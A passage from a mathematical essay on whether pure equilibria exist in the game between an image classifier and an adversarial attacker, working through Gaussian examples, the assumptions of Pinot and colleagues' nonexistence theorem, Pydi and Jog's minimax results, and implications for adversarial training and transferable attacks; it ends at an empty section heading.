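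He, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained networks on CIFAR10 with the same one-step attack until the networks' accuracy against it suddenly became very high. They then gave each image a random label and computed the attack as if that label were the true one. With ten classes, a network that used only the picture would predict the random label about 10% of the time. The network trained with a budget of 16 brightness steps predicted it more than 90% of the time, so it was mostly using the perturbation and ignoring the picture. With a budget of 8 steps, the rate was only about 40%, so that network still relied partly on the picture.

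Leaking can also distort the evaluation of a defence. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) studied defences for CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. These defences try to reverse the shift that an attack seems to have caused in the model's internal representation of an image. On average over 12 data sets, CLIP classified 66.5% of unperturbed images correctly. When the researchers attacked every image, including those that CLIP already got wrong, and then applied a strong correction, the measured accuracy rose as high as 85.3%. The attack had pushed each image away from its true class, so reversing the push moved it towards that class, even if CLIP had misclassified the original image. Without a preceding attack, the same correction fixed almost none of the misclassified images. At the settings published for one of these defences, the effect was much smaller,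 between 0.5 and 4.5 percentage points.

Malik and colleagues solve the problem of label leaking by attacking only images that the undefended model gets right. The penalized attacker in the Gaussian example already follows this rule, but the labels still leak because the defender in the game chooses a classifier for the attacked distribution as a whole. That defender can use the fact that other images have moved away, which a correction applied to one image at a time cannot do. Malik and colleagues regard accuracy above the no-attack level as a sign of faulty measurement. This rule is sensible for testing a defence against an attacker who wants to do harm, but in the game such accuracy is a correct result for a defender who replies to a fixed attack.

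### What happens after the reply

The flipped classifier has a lower error rate against the first attack map, but an attacker who knows about the flip will choose a different map. The flipped classifier has three boundary points, at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the attacker can exploit all of them. It misclassifies the +1 inputs below −0.5 and between 0 and 0.5 without any attack. The attacker can move the +1 inputs between −0.5 and 0 and between 0.5 and 1 across a boundary, so all the +1 inputs below 1, which are half of the class, become errors. The error rate rises to 0.500, the same as guessing. The attacker has to move 0.283 of the inputs, so the score is 0.500 − 0.142 = 0.358.

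After the second attack, the flipped classifier misclassifies every input between −1 and 1, so the defender can reply again by reversing all outputs in that range. This lowers the error rate against the second attack to 0.023, but a third attack can raise it to 0.691.

| Classifier | Error without an attack | Error against the previous attack | Error under the best attack on it | Attacker's best score |
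|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x$ | 0.159 | – | 0.309 | 0.234 |
| After the first reply | 0.217 | 0.067 | 0.500 | 0.358 |
| After the second reply | 0.306 | 0.023 | 0.691 | 0.499 |

Each reply is nearly perfect against the attack that prompted it but worse than its predecessor against the attack that follows. The defender keeps adding stripes of alternating labels, and each new boundary puts more inputs within the attacker's reach. Of the three classifiers, the sign of $x$ has the lowest error rate under the best attack on it, so a defender who had to commit first would prefer it to either reply, even though it cannot be part of an equilibrium.

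He and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a trained network. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, one of their networks classified 75.9% of unperturbed images correctly and 99.3% of images under the one-step attack it had trained on. Its accuracy was 0.1% under an attack that recomputes the gradient over several smaller steps. One of the 64 channels in its first layer was responsible for most of its success against the one-step attack. Removing that channel lowered accuracy under the one-step attack to 13.0% but changed accuracy on unperturbed images by only 0.4 percentage points.

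An endless series of replies does not by itself prove that a game has no equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) describes a simple game with linear classifiers in which the players may keep replying to each other forever, although an equilibrium exists. In the game of Pinot and colleagues, the lack of an equilibrium follows from Theorem 1, which covers every classifier with a non-empty strip, not just those that appear in such a series.

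## The equilibrium that exists when attacks cost nothing

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on the penalty, which is the attacker's only reason to leave an input alone when moving it would not cause a new error. Without the penalty, the attacker loses nothing by moving such inputs too, and a pure equilibrium can exist.

### Shifting both classes in the Gaussian example

The worked example has two Gaussian classes, a classifier that predicts the sign of $x$ and a budget of 0.5. If $\lambda$ is zero and the rest stays the same, the attacker moves every +1 input 0.5 to the left and every −1 input 0.5 to the right. Both curves keep their shape, and their means move from +1 and −1 to +0.5 and −0.5.

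The +1 curve is still the higher one exactly where $x$ is positive, so the sign of $x$ is also the Bayes classifier for the attacked inputs and a best response to this attack. Its error rate is the probability that a normal variable falls more than half a standard deviation below its mean, which is 0.309. The attack is also a best response to the classifier, so the pair is a pure equilibrium. An attack can make the classifier get a +1 input wrong only if the input started at or below 0.5, and the shift already turns all of those inputs into errors.

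The selective attack, which moves only the inputs in the two attackable strips, also produces an error rate of 0.309, but it leaves a different mix of labels. For each label, the table gives the share of all inputs that have that label and lie between 0 and 0.5. It also gives the error rates of the original classifier and of the one that flips its output on both strips.

| Attack | +1 inputs in the strip | −1 inputs in the strip | Error of the sign of $x$ | Error after flipping |
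|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.046 | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| Selective | 0 | 0.121 | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| Full shift | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.309 | 0.350 |

The +1 inputs that end up in the strip after the full shift started between 0.5 and 1. They are too far from the boundary for any allowed move to cause an error, so moving them doesn't help the attacker against a fixed classifier. But they fill the region that the selective attack empties of +1 inputs, so if the defender flipped the output there, it would now add more errors than it removed.

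When attacks carry no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), both attacks are best responses to the classifier that predicts the sign of $x$, but only the full shift makes that classifier a best response. The equilibrium therefore relies on the attacker choosing the full shift from many equally good attacks. Any positive $\lambda$ makes the attacker prefer the selective attack.

The same construction works for other budgets. For a budget $\varepsilon$ below 1, the full shift moves the means to $\pm(1-\varepsilon)$, and the error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-(1-\varepsilon)$. At a budget of 1, the attacker can make the two curves coincide, and every classifier then has an error rate of 0.5, provided its boundary has probability zero. For larger budgets, the attacker should still shift by only 1, since shifting further would separate the curves again. The defender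 should no longer classify by the sign of $x$, because an attacker who knows this can push the error rate above 0.5. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an error rate of 0.5 under any attack, and it forms an equilibrium with the shift by 1.

### Is this equilibrium pathological?

Pinot and colleagues draw this attack for two bell curves and call the resulting equilibrium "pathological (and trivial)". They describe the attacker as moving every point towards the decision boundary by the full budget, with the defender unable to do anything about it. More precisely, each class moves towards the other, so inputs already on the wrong side move away from the boundary. Moving them back towards it would correct some errors. Pinot and colleagues object that a real attacker has some reason to avoid unnecessary perturbations, which is also why they added the penalty.

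In most of the literature, though, attacks carry no penalty. Pydi and Jog call this the standard formulation of adversarial risk and present Pinot and colleagues' attacker as the variant. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) likewise limits the attacker only by the size of the perturbation. So do Meunier and colleagues, who include Pinot and two collaborators from the 2020 paper. They say the 2020 result concerns "regularized adversaries" and that such findings depend on how one defines the attacker.

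Pinot and colleagues keep the limit on each perturbation and add a penalty to it. Pydi and Jog's account of the difference is slightly off, because they write that the penalty replaces the limit. In the Gaussian example, the players therefore have the same strategies with and without the penalty, so the penalty alone determines whether the pair is an equilibrium.

Both models are defensible because they serve different purposes. Attacks that cost nothing are the right model for a defender who wants a guarantee against every perturbation within the budget. Predicting what a real attacker will do requires including the cost, since few real attackers would alter every input for no benefit. The extra perturbations are unnecessary against a fixed classifier, but when the defender can respond, they keep the defender from flipping the strips.

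### An equilibrium for any two classes

The Gaussian example is symmetric and one-dimensional, so its equilibrium could be a coincidence. Pydi and Jog proved in their 2022 paper that it is not. In their game the defender picks any measurable region $A$ of the input space and labels it +1, with −1 everywhere else. The attacker picks two perturbed distributions, $\mu'_{-1}$ and $\mu'_1$, one for each class. The error rate is

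$$r(A,\mu'_{-1},\mu'_1) = \nu_{-1}\,\mu'_{-1}(A) + \nu_1\,\mu'_1(A^c),$$

where $A^c$ is the region outside $A$. The attacker must be able to turn each original distribution into the perturbed one without moving any probability mass by more than $\varepsilon$. In technical terms, the two distributions lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other in the ∞-Wasserstein distance.

Their Theorem 8 covers Euclidean space of any dimension, with any norm, any budget, any two class distributions and any class probabilities. It states that

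$$\max_{\mu'_{-1},\,\mu'_1}\;\min_{A}\; r(A,\mu'_{-1},\mu'_1) \;=\; \min_{A}\;\max_{\mu'_{-1},\,\mu'_1}\; r(A,\mu'_{-1},\mu'_1)$$

and that some pair of distributions and some region attain the two sides. Together they form a pure equilibrium. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) restates the theorem and concludes that the player who chooses first has no advantage. It is perhaps more surprising that this player has no disadvantage either. The attacker can commit to the right pair of distributions without seeing the classifier and still cause as many errors as an attacker who knows the defender's best classifier.

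Write $v(A)$ for the highest probability that the attacker can place in a region $A$, which is the original probability of $A$ enlarged by $\varepsilon$ on all sides. The proof rests on the fact that for any two regions,

$$v(A\cup B) + v(A\cap B) \;\le\; v(A) + v(B).$$

For example, let $A$ be the interval from 0 to 1 and $B$ the interval from 2 to 3, with a budget of 0.6. An attack can move an input at 1.5 into either interval, so that input counts twice on the right-hand side. It counts only once on the left, because an attack can move it into the union but not into the intersection, which is empty. In general, enlarging a union gives the union of the enlarged regions, but enlarging an intersection can give less than the intersection of the enlarged regions.

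Pydi and Jog use this inequality to apply a theorem from robust statistics that Huber and Strassen published in 1973. Huber and Strassen studied how to decide which of two sets of distributions a sample comes from. If the upper probabilities of both sets satisfy the inequality, there is a pair of distributions, one from each set, that is hardest to tell apart. The lowest error rate achievable on that pair equals the lowest that any single test can guarantee for all pairs. In the classification game, the hardest pair is the attacker's equilibrium strategy, and the test that achieves this guarantee is the defender's.

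Theorem 8 does not automatically carry over to Pinot and colleagues' game with $\lambda = 0$, because Pydi and Jog's version also lets the defender use regions with very irregular boundaries and the attacker use perturbed distributions that no attack map produces.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, extended the result from the error rate to the smoother losses that training algorithms minimize in its place, such as the exponential loss. They proved for a broad class of these losses, again with unpenalized attacks in Euclidean space, that the max-min and min-max values are equal and that both players have strategies that attain them. The defender's optimal function may have to take the values plus and minus infinity.

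### Matching inputs and moving them to their midpoint

Pydi and Jog give a second proof that works in more general spaces and shows more directly what the attacker does. It requires the midpoint property, meaning that for any two points there is a third exactly halfway between them. Every normed space has this property. A space containing only two points at distance 1 lacks it, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could not move both to the same point.

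Suppose the classes are equally likely. Match the −1 inputs with the +1 inputs in pairs so that as few pairs as possible are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and let $D_\varepsilon$ be the share of pairs that are. The attacker can move both members of any closer pair to their midpoint. There they are indistinguishable, and whichever label the classifier gives the midpoint, it gets one of the two wrong. Every classifier therefore has an adversarial risk of at least

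$$\tfrac12\,(1-D_\varepsilon).$$

A duality theorem from optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, shows that classifiers can get arbitrarily close to this bound. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, had already derived this formula for the lowest possible adversarial risk. They also worked out the best matchings and classifiers for one-dimensional normal, uniform and triangular distributions. The 2022 paper adds that the attacker can force the same error rate by committing first, with the midpoint attack.

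In the Gaussian example with a budget of 0.5, 61.7% of the inputs can be matched with an input of the other class at a distance of 1 or less. The formula halves this to give an error rate of 0.309, the same as in the full-shift equilibrium. The midpoint attack reaches this rate by moving only the matched inputs, by 0.5 each, and leaving the other 38.3% in place. Afterwards the two labels are equally common at every point between −0.5 and 0.5, so flipping the output there doesn't change the defender's error rate.

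For classes of unequal size, Pydi and Jog match the smaller class with a part of the larger one. Their conclusion for a general space with the midpoint property is weaker than for Euclidean space, although they announce a pure equilibrium for both settings in the introduction. In the general setting, the theorems establish that the max-min and min-max values are equal, but they do not guarantee that any region attains the min-max or, when the classes are unequal in size, that an optimal pair of perturbed distributions exists. Pydi and Jog acknowledge in a remark that an approximate equilibrium always exists, for any positive tolerance.

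### What "pure" means for the attacker

The midpoint attack is not an attack map, because a map must send all +1 inputs at a given position to the same place. Only some of those inputs have a partner within reach, and the attacker moves only those. Pydi and Jog still call the equilibrium pure because each player picks a single object, the defender a region and the attacker a pair of distributions. Meunier and colleagues allow the attacker the same perturbed distributions but call this attacker randomized, since producing such a distribution may require moving an input to a random point within the budget. The defender's strategy is deterministic under both definitions.

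Splitting does not help an attacker who already knows the classifier, because some attack map then does as well as any perturbed distribution, but it can help an attacker who has to commit first. A small example adapted from Meunier and colleagues, with the budget reduced from 1 to 0.5, shows this. Half of all inputs have the label −1 and lie at 0. The rest have the label +1, with a quarter of all inputs at −1 and a quarter at 1.

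To classify the inputs at 0 correctly under attack, the classifier must output −1 on the whole interval from −0.5 to 0.5. The attacker can then move every +1 input into that interval, causing errors on half of all inputs. If the classifier instead outputs +1 anywhere in the interval, the attacker can move all the inputs at 0 there, and these are also half of the total. The adversarial risk is therefore at least 0.5 for every classifier, and a classifier that always outputs −1 achieves this value.

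An attacker who may split the inputs at 0 sends half of them to −0.5 and half to 0.5, and moves the +1 inputs to the same two points. Each point then holds equal shares of both labels, so no classifier has an error rate below 0.5. This attack and the classifier that always outputs −1 form an equilibrium. An attack map, however, must send all the inputs at 0 to one point. There they can overlap with the +1 inputs from only one side, which make up a quarter of all inputs, and a defender who knows the map can classify everything else correctly. The attacker can therefore guarantee an error rate of only 0.25, while the defender cannot guarantee one below 0.5. With attack maps alone, this game has no pure equilibrium, even though attacks carry no penalty.

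This example depends on a single point with probability one half. In the Gaussian example, every point has probability zero and the full shift is an ordinary attack map, so that equilibrium is pure in the strictest sense.

### What survives when the attacker pays a little

For small penalties, the contrast between Pydi and Jog's result and that of Pinot and colleagues is less sharp than Pydi and Jog describe. The following bound appears in neither paper but can be derived from the definitions in a few lines.

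Let $(h^*,\phi^*)$ be a pure equilibrium of the game with free attacks, and add a penalty $\lambda\,\Omega$. Since the penalty does not depend on the classifier, $h^*$ is still a best response to $\phi^*$, and the defender gains nothing by switching. The attacker may gain something. But a penalty can only lower the score of another attack $\phi$, and no attack causes more errors against $h^*$ than $\phi^*$ does. Therefore

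$$S(h^*,\phi) \;\le\; R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h^*,\phi) \;\le\; R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h^*,\phi^*) = S(h^*,\phi^*) + \lambda\,\Omega(\phi^*).$$

In the penalized game, the attacker can gain at most $\lambda\,\Omega(\phi^*)$, the penalty on the equilibrium attack, by switching to another attack. This gain is at most $\lambda$ under the mass penalty and $\lambda\varepsilon$ under the norm penalty, so the equilibrium of the unpenalized game is an approximate equilibrium of the penalized game, with a tolerance that goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. The max-min and min-max values of the penalized game also differ by at most $\lambda\,\Omega(\phi^*)$.

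In the Gaussian example, the full shift moves every input by 0.5, so the mass penalty is 1 and the norm penalty is 0.5. The attacker's best deviation is the selective attack, which causes the same errors but moves only 15.0% of the inputs. Under the mass penalty, the attacker gains $\lambda(1 - 0.150)$, or 0.0085 for $\lambda = 0.01$.

| $\lambda$ | Score of the full shift (mass penalty) | Score of the selective attack (mass penalty) | Gain (mass penalty) | Gain (norm penalty) |
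|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.299 | 0.307 | 0.0085 | 0.0046 |
| 0.1 | 0.209 | 0.294 | 0.085 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | −0.191 | 0.234 | 0.425 | 0.230 |

A game without an attack penalty can have several equilibria, and those whose attacks would incur smaller penalties are better approximate equilibria of the penalized game. The midpoint attack moves only 61.7% of the inputs, so under a mass penalty, which depends on the share of inputs moved, the attacker's gain from deviating falls to 0.0047 for $\lambda = 0.01$. The approximation is useless for large $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the attacker's gain from abandoning the full shift exceeds the error rate that the attack causes.

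Exact equilibria thus vanish at any positive $\lambda$, as Theorem 1 implies, but near-equilibria remain while $\lambda$ is small. Whether a real attacker would stay at one depends on what the attacker knows. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a classifier that will not change, switching from the full shift to the selective attack raises the attacker's score by 0.0085. If the defender can reply by flipping the strips, the selective attack's score drops from 0.307 to 0.065, whereas the full shift scores at least 0.299 against every classifier. An attacker who has to choose before seeing the classifier would do much better to accept the penalty for the perturbations that Pinot and colleagues call unnecessary.

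## The assumptions of the nonexistence proof and the cases where it fails

Theorem 1 requires more than a positive penalty. Pinot and colleagues mention only the penalty and its weight in the theorem, and the other conditions are either part of the set-up or unstated. The proof uses several of them at the step where the strip on the +1 side, after a best attack, contains −1 inputs but no +1 inputs.

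Pinot and colleagues do not discuss what happens when a condition fails. The counterexamples below are original calculations, not published results, unless a source is named. Readers can check them using only the definitions of the game.

### Both classes near the boundary

The full-support assumption, that inputs of both labels occur in every ball, guarantees that the strip contains −1 inputs. Without this assumption, the strip may contain none, and then flipping the output there gains nothing.

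Suppose the −1 inputs are uniform on the interval from −2 to −1, the +1 inputs are uniform on the interval from 1 to 2, the budget is 0.5, and the classifier predicts the sign of $x$. The strip from 0 to 0.5 contains no inputs. Every +1 input starts at 1 or above, so any allowed move leaves it at 0.5 or above, and the classifier still gets it right. The same holds for the −1 inputs by symmetry. The attacker's best response is therefore to do nothing, which scores 0, and no classifier can push the score below 0 against an attacker who does nothing. This classifier and this attacker form a pure equilibrium for every positive $\lambda$ and either penalty.

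This works in any number of dimensions if the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Meunier and colleagues show in an appendix that a nearest-neighbour rule then makes no errors with or without an attack. Their formula has the two distances the wrong way round for their own definition of an error. With $S_y$ for the set where the inputs with label $y$ lie, the correct version is the sign of

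$$g(x) = d(x, S_{-1}) - d(x, S_{1}).$$

An attacked +1 input is at most $\varepsilon$ from its own class and more than $\varepsilon$ from the other, so $g$ remains positive. Since $g$ is continuous, the rule is a permitted classifier in Pinot and colleagues' game, and it forms an equilibrium with the strategy of not attacking.

A little noise can destroy this equilibrium. If 0.1% of each class in the example followed a standard normal distribution instead, both classes would have inputs everywhere, so Theorem 1 would apply and the game would have no exact equilibrium. But the sign of $x$ could misclassify only the noisy inputs, so neither player could gain more than 0.001 by abandoning the old pair, which would still be a very good approximate equilibrium.

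### A boundary within reach

The proof also assumes that the classifier has a boundary. Pinot and colleagues infer from their lemmas that the attack leaves no inputs of one label in some strip of positive width along the boundary, and then that this strip contains inputs of the other label. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no boundary, so its strips are empty and the second inference fails.

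Such a classifier can be part of an equilibrium even when both classes have inputs everywhere. Suppose 90% of inputs are labeled +1 and 10% are labeled −1, and both classes follow the same standard normal distribution. The label is then +1 with probability 0.9 at every point, so without an attack, a classifier that always outputs +1 has the lowest possible error rate, 0.1. No perturbation changes its output, so the attacker can only lose by attacking. This classifier and the choice not to attack therefore form a pure equilibrium with a score of 0.1. The example meets every stated assumption of Theorem 1, so the theorem needs an additional condition to exclude it.

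An equilibrium can also exist when the two classes have different distributions. Suppose the −1 inputs are standard normal and the +1 inputs are normal with the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. The −1 density is at most twice the +1 density, and it reaches that ratio at 0. If at least two thirds of all inputs have the label +1, this label is at least as probable as −1 at every point, so always predicting +1 is again part of an equilibrium.

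In the earlier worked example, where the two normal distributions have means +1 and −1 and the same standard deviation, no imbalance between the labels is large enough to make one label more probable for every input. Even if 99.9% of inputs have the label +1, −1 is more probable below −3.45. Theorem 1 is correct in this case but has little bearing on the game, because a classifier that always outputs +1 and an attacker that does nothing are nearly in equilibrium. The attacker cannot gain by switching, and the defender can lower the error rate of 0.001 by only about 0.000003.

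### An input space without wide gaps

A classifier that uses both labels can also lack a strip if the input space has a gap where the boundary can lie. Let the input space consist of the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and let the two labels be equally likely. Of the +1 inputs, 90% are in the right interval and 10% in the left, and for the −1 inputs the proportions are reversed. Inputs are uniform within each interval, so both labels occur everywhere in the input space, unlike in the example with separate classes.

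Classifying by the sign of $x$ gives an error rate of 0.1, the lowest possible. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 cannot move any input from one interval to the other, so its best response is to do nothing, and the classifier and this null attack form a pure equilibrium. In Pinot and colleagues' game, an attack map must send inputs to points of the input space, so a gap wider than $\varepsilon$ is enough. If the attacker could also move inputs into the gap, the gap would have to be wider than $2\varepsilon$, as it is here.

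The paper's main text allows any subset of Euclidean space as the input space, so it covers this case. The proofs are in the supplement, which excludes this case by assuming a normed vector space. In a normed vector space, a straight line connects any point with output +1 to any point with another output. The function $g$ first reaches zero somewhere on this line, and the points just before that are in the strip.

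The same argument works for the set of images in the paper's experiments, a cube with 3,072 dimensions. Digital images actually form a grid of separate points in this cube, since each pixel has only 256 possible values. Neighbouring points are one brightness step apart and the usual budget is 8 steps, so any classifier that uses both labels on the grid still has a strip. The argument would fail for black-and-white images with pixel values of 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.5 per pixel, because the attacker could not change them at all.

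### What the exceptions have in common

In all three exceptions, the attacker does nothing. This is true of every pure equilibrium in the penalized game if $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and, for the norm penalty, $\lambda\varepsilon$ is below 1.

To see why, suppose $h$ and $\phi$ form a pure equilibrium in which the attacker moves some +1 inputs with positive probability. Since the attack is a best response, these inputs started in the strip on the +1 side and ended where $g \le 0$.

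Some +1 inputs may have moved from where $g$ is positive to where $g$ is negative. Each landed within $\varepsilon$ of its starting point, so it is in the strip on the −1 side. The attacker has moved all −1 inputs out of that strip, so only +1 inputs remain there, and $h$ labels them −1. This violates Lemma 3.

If none landed there, they are all on the boundary, where $h$ outputs 0 and is wrong about every input. The defender can then make $g$ positive on a closed set that contains most of these inputs and change it hardly anywhere else. This corrects more errors than it adds, so $h$ was not a best response. The same reasoning applies to −1 inputs.

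The attacker therefore moves nothing, apart from inputs with total probability zero. For $h$ to be a best response, it must have the lowest error rate of all permitted classifiers on unperturbed inputs. For doing nothing to be the attacker's best response, no correctly classified inputs can lie in the strips. Conversely, these two conditions are enough for an equilibrium. A pure equilibrium thus exists exactly when some permitted classifier $h$ satisfies

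$$R(h) = \min_{h'} R(h') \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\phi} R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h,\phi) = R(h).$$

In words, some classifier that is optimal without an attack must lose no accuracy under attack.

This argument doesn't require full support or a connected input space, because it is based on the inputs that the attacker moves. Pinot and colleagues instead use the inputs of the other class that were in the strip from the start, so they have to assume that some exist.

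The condition also covers cases that Theorem 1 does not. In the example with four inputs, −3 and −0.5 have the label −1, and 0.4 and 2 have the label +1. The classes have probability zero almost everywhere, so the full-support assumption fails. An optimal classifier makes no errors on these inputs, so it must have a boundary point between −0.5 and 0.4. The best place for this point is the midpoint, −0.05, which is 0.45 from both inputs. If the budget is below 0.45, the attacker cannot move either input to the midpoint, and a pure equilibrium exists. With a larger budget, such as the original 1, the attacker can always move at least one of the two inputs to the boundary point, wherever it is placed between them, so no pure equilibrium exists.

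With full support and a Euclidean input space, any classifier that uses both labels has correctly classified inputs in a strip, so only the two constant classifiers can be part of an equilibrium. A constant classifier is optimal exactly when its label is at least as probable as the other in every region. Theorem 1 therefore becomes correct with the added assumption that each label is strictly more probable than the other in some region.

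### The limits on the penalty weight

For the mass penalty, the upper limit on $\lambda$ is exact. A successful attack on one input contributes $1-\lambda$, which is negative if $\lambda$ is above 1, so the attacker never moves any input. In the Gaussian example with equally likely classes, classifying by the sign of $x$ and not attacking then form an equilibrium with a score of 0.159. This pair is still an equilibrium at $\lambda = 1$, where a successful attack and no attack are equally good for the attacker.

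When $\lambda$ is just below 1, the same pair is an approximate equilibrium. The defender has no better classifier for unperturbed inputs, and the attacker can gain $0.150\,(1-\lambda)$ by attacking the 15.0% of inputs in the strips, which is 0.015 for $\lambda = 0.9$. At $\lambda = 0$, attacks carry no penalty and an exact equilibrium exists. Near $\lambda = 0$, the sign of $x$ with the full shift is closer to an equilibrium, and the attacker can gain $0.850\,\lambda$ by deviating from it. The two gains are equal at $\lambda = 0.15$, where both are about 0.127. For any other $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the attacker can gain less than this from one of the pairs.

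The norm penalty has no such upper limit, and no pure equilibrium exists for any finite $\lambda$ above zero. If $\lambda\varepsilon$ exceeds 1, the attacker still moves every correctly classified input closer than $1/\lambda$ to the boundary onto it, and the defender can again gain by changing the classifier. With $\lambda = 10$ and a budget of 0.5, the strip of such inputs extends only 0.1 on each side of the boundary. In the Gaussian example, 2.5% of all inputs lie in this strip and are correctly classified, and the attacker gains only about 0.0125 by leaving the no-attack pair.

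A large $\lambda$ creates an equilibrium under the norm penalty if no inputs are close to the boundary. In the four-input example with a budget of 1, the nearest inputs are 0.45 from a boundary at −0.05. With $\lambda = 2.5$, moving either one to the boundary incurs a penalty of 1.125 and gains 1, so the attacker does nothing.

### The defender's freedom to flip the output

The argument for Lemma 3 fails if the defender cannot choose the flipped classifier. Suppose the defender in the Gaussian example can choose only between the sign of $x$ and its exact opposite. Against the attacker's best response to the sign of $x$, the sign of $x$ has an error rate of 0.309 and its opposite has an error rate of at least 0.691. The defender has no reason to switch, so the sign of $x$ and that best response form a pure equilibrium in which the attacker does attack.

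Restricting the defender does not always have this effect. If the defender can choose any single threshold, predicting −1 below it and +1 above it, the sign of $x$ is still not a best response to the best attack on it, because moving the threshold from 0 to 0.5 lowers the error rate from 0.309 to 0.188 under either penalty. The restriction has to exclude every reply that improves on $h$, which depends on the game. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, for instance, the defender can choose only linear classifiers and a pure equilibrium exists.

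### The error rate as the loss

The error rate counts each input as right or wrong. Other loss functions use the size of the classifier's score $g(x)$ as well as its sign, and many are convex, meaning that the loss of an average of two classifiers is at most the average of their losses. Meunier and colleagues prove that the max-min and min-max values are equal for deterministic classifiers when the set of classifiers is convex and the loss is convex, bounded, and never jumps down at a limit. The attacker in their theorem faces no penalty for moving inputs and may split the inputs at one point among several destinations.

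The result follows from a minimax theorem by Fan, which applies because the attacker's possible distributions form a compact convex set and the expected loss is linear in the distribution and convex in the classifier. The attacker always has an optimal strategy. Meunier and colleagues say the defender has one too if the set of classifiers is compact. The defender's result also requires that the loss never jump up at a limit of classifiers, a condition they include in their main theorem but omit here.

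When attacks carry no penalty, the contrast between a convex loss and the error rate is small, since Pydi and Jog prove that the two values are also equal for the error rate when the defender can choose any region. But the argument from Fan's theorem still works when attacks are penalized. Both penalties are averages over the individual moves, so the score remains linear in the attacker's plan of which inputs to move where. The penalties also cannot jump up at a limit of such plans, which preserves the continuity that the theorem requires. So for a convex loss, the two values are equal in the penalized game too, if the attacker may split inputs.

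A small example has an exact equilibrium without any splitting. Half of the inputs are at 0.4 with the label +1, and the other half are at −0.4 with the label −1. The budget is 0.5, and the attacker is subject to the norm penalty with $\lambda = 0.2$. The defender can choose any continuous score $g$ with values between −1 and 1, and the loss is

$$1 - y\,g(x),$$

which is 0 for a fully confident correct answer and 2 for a fully confident wrong one. Let the defender choose $g(x) = 0.2x$, cut off at −1 and 1, and let the attacker move all inputs to 0.

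Moving an input a distance $t$ towards the other class raises its loss by $0.2t$ and incurs a penalty of $0.2t$. The attacker gains nothing from any move, so moving every input to 0 is as good as moving none. At 0 the two labels are equally common, so the average loss is 1 whatever value $g$ has there, and the defender cannot improve either. The classifier $g$ and the attack that moves every input to 0 are therefore a pure equilibrium, with a score of $1 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.92$.

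If the loss is the error rate and nothing else changes, there is no pure equilibrium, because the two groups of inputs are only 0.8 apart and the budget is 0.5. At the pair just described, the classifier outputs 0 at the point 0 and gets every input wrong. Adding 0.01 to $g$ would correct half of the errors. This barely changes the convex loss for either label, and the two changes cancel out.

An equilibrium for a convex loss is therefore not automatically an equilibrium for the error rate. Meunier and colleagues give a more general reason for the limited scope of their result, citing proofs by Bao, Scott and Sugiyama and by Cranko and colleagues that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate when inputs are under attack. Fan's theorem also does not apply directly to the error rate. Pydi and Jog note that it does not cover a defender who chooses arbitrary decision regions, so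 they needed other tools.

### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | Use in the proof | Case with a pure equilibrium when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks are not free ($\lambda > 0$) | The attacker leaves misclassified inputs in the strip | Gaussian example with $\lambda = 0$: sign of $x$ and the full shift |
| $\lambda < 1$ (mass penalty) | Every successful attack is worth its price | Gaussian example with $\lambda \ge 1$: sign of $x$ and no attack |
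| $\lambda\varepsilon < 1$ (norm penalty) | The attacker empties the whole strip | None with full support, since a thinner strip is enough; four inputs with $\lambda = 2.5$ and a budget of 1 |
| Both classes have inputs everywhere | The strip contains inputs of the other class | Classes more than $2\varepsilon$ apart |
| Each label is more probable somewhere (unstated) | An optimal classifier has a boundary | 90% against 10% with the same normal distribution: constant classifier and no attack |
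| No wide gaps in the input space | A classifier that uses both labels has a strip | Two distant clusters, each with both labels |
| The defender can use any continuous function | The flipped classifier is available | Only the sign of $x$ and its opposite are allowed |
| The loss is the error rate | An attack on an input succeeds fully or not at all | Two groups of inputs with the loss $1 - y\,g(x)$ |

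## What the missing equilibrium implies for adversarial training and transferable attacks

Pinot and colleagues draw two practical conclusions from Theorem 1, one about attackers who do not know the classifier and one about adversarial training, the standard defence of training a classifier on attacked inputs. Both conclusions are stronger than the theorem justifies.

### Attacks on an unknown classifier

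An attack is transferable if it succeeds against many classifiers, including ones that the attacker has never seen. Pinot and colleagues relate such attacks to the max-min problem, in which the attacker commits first. They infer from Theorem 1 that the attacker always does strictly worse there than in the min-max problem:

$$\sup_{\phi}\,\inf_{h}\, S(h,\phi) \;<\; \inf_{h}\,\sup_{\phi}\, S(h,\phi).$$

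They call this "no free lunch for transferable attacks", because an attacker has to give up some effectiveness to gain transferability.

The lack of an equilibrium alone does not prove this. *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (2025) shows in its general statement that a game can also lack a saddle point because the two values agree but some player has no strategy that attains them. Suppose the defender names any number above zero, and that number is the score whatever the attacker does. Both values are zero, but there is no equilibrium, because the defender can always lower the score by naming a smaller number.

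If both players have finitely many strategies, each always has a best one, and the inference is valid. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* gives an example with measured payoffs, in which the attacker computes perturbations on a substitute model and applies them to the defender's model. In the ImageNet game without a pure equilibrium, an attacker who commits to a defended substitute causes an error rate of at least 34.84%. An attacker who knows the defender's choice can always cause at least 36.41%, so the gap is 1.57 percentage points.

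### A condition that makes the gap strict

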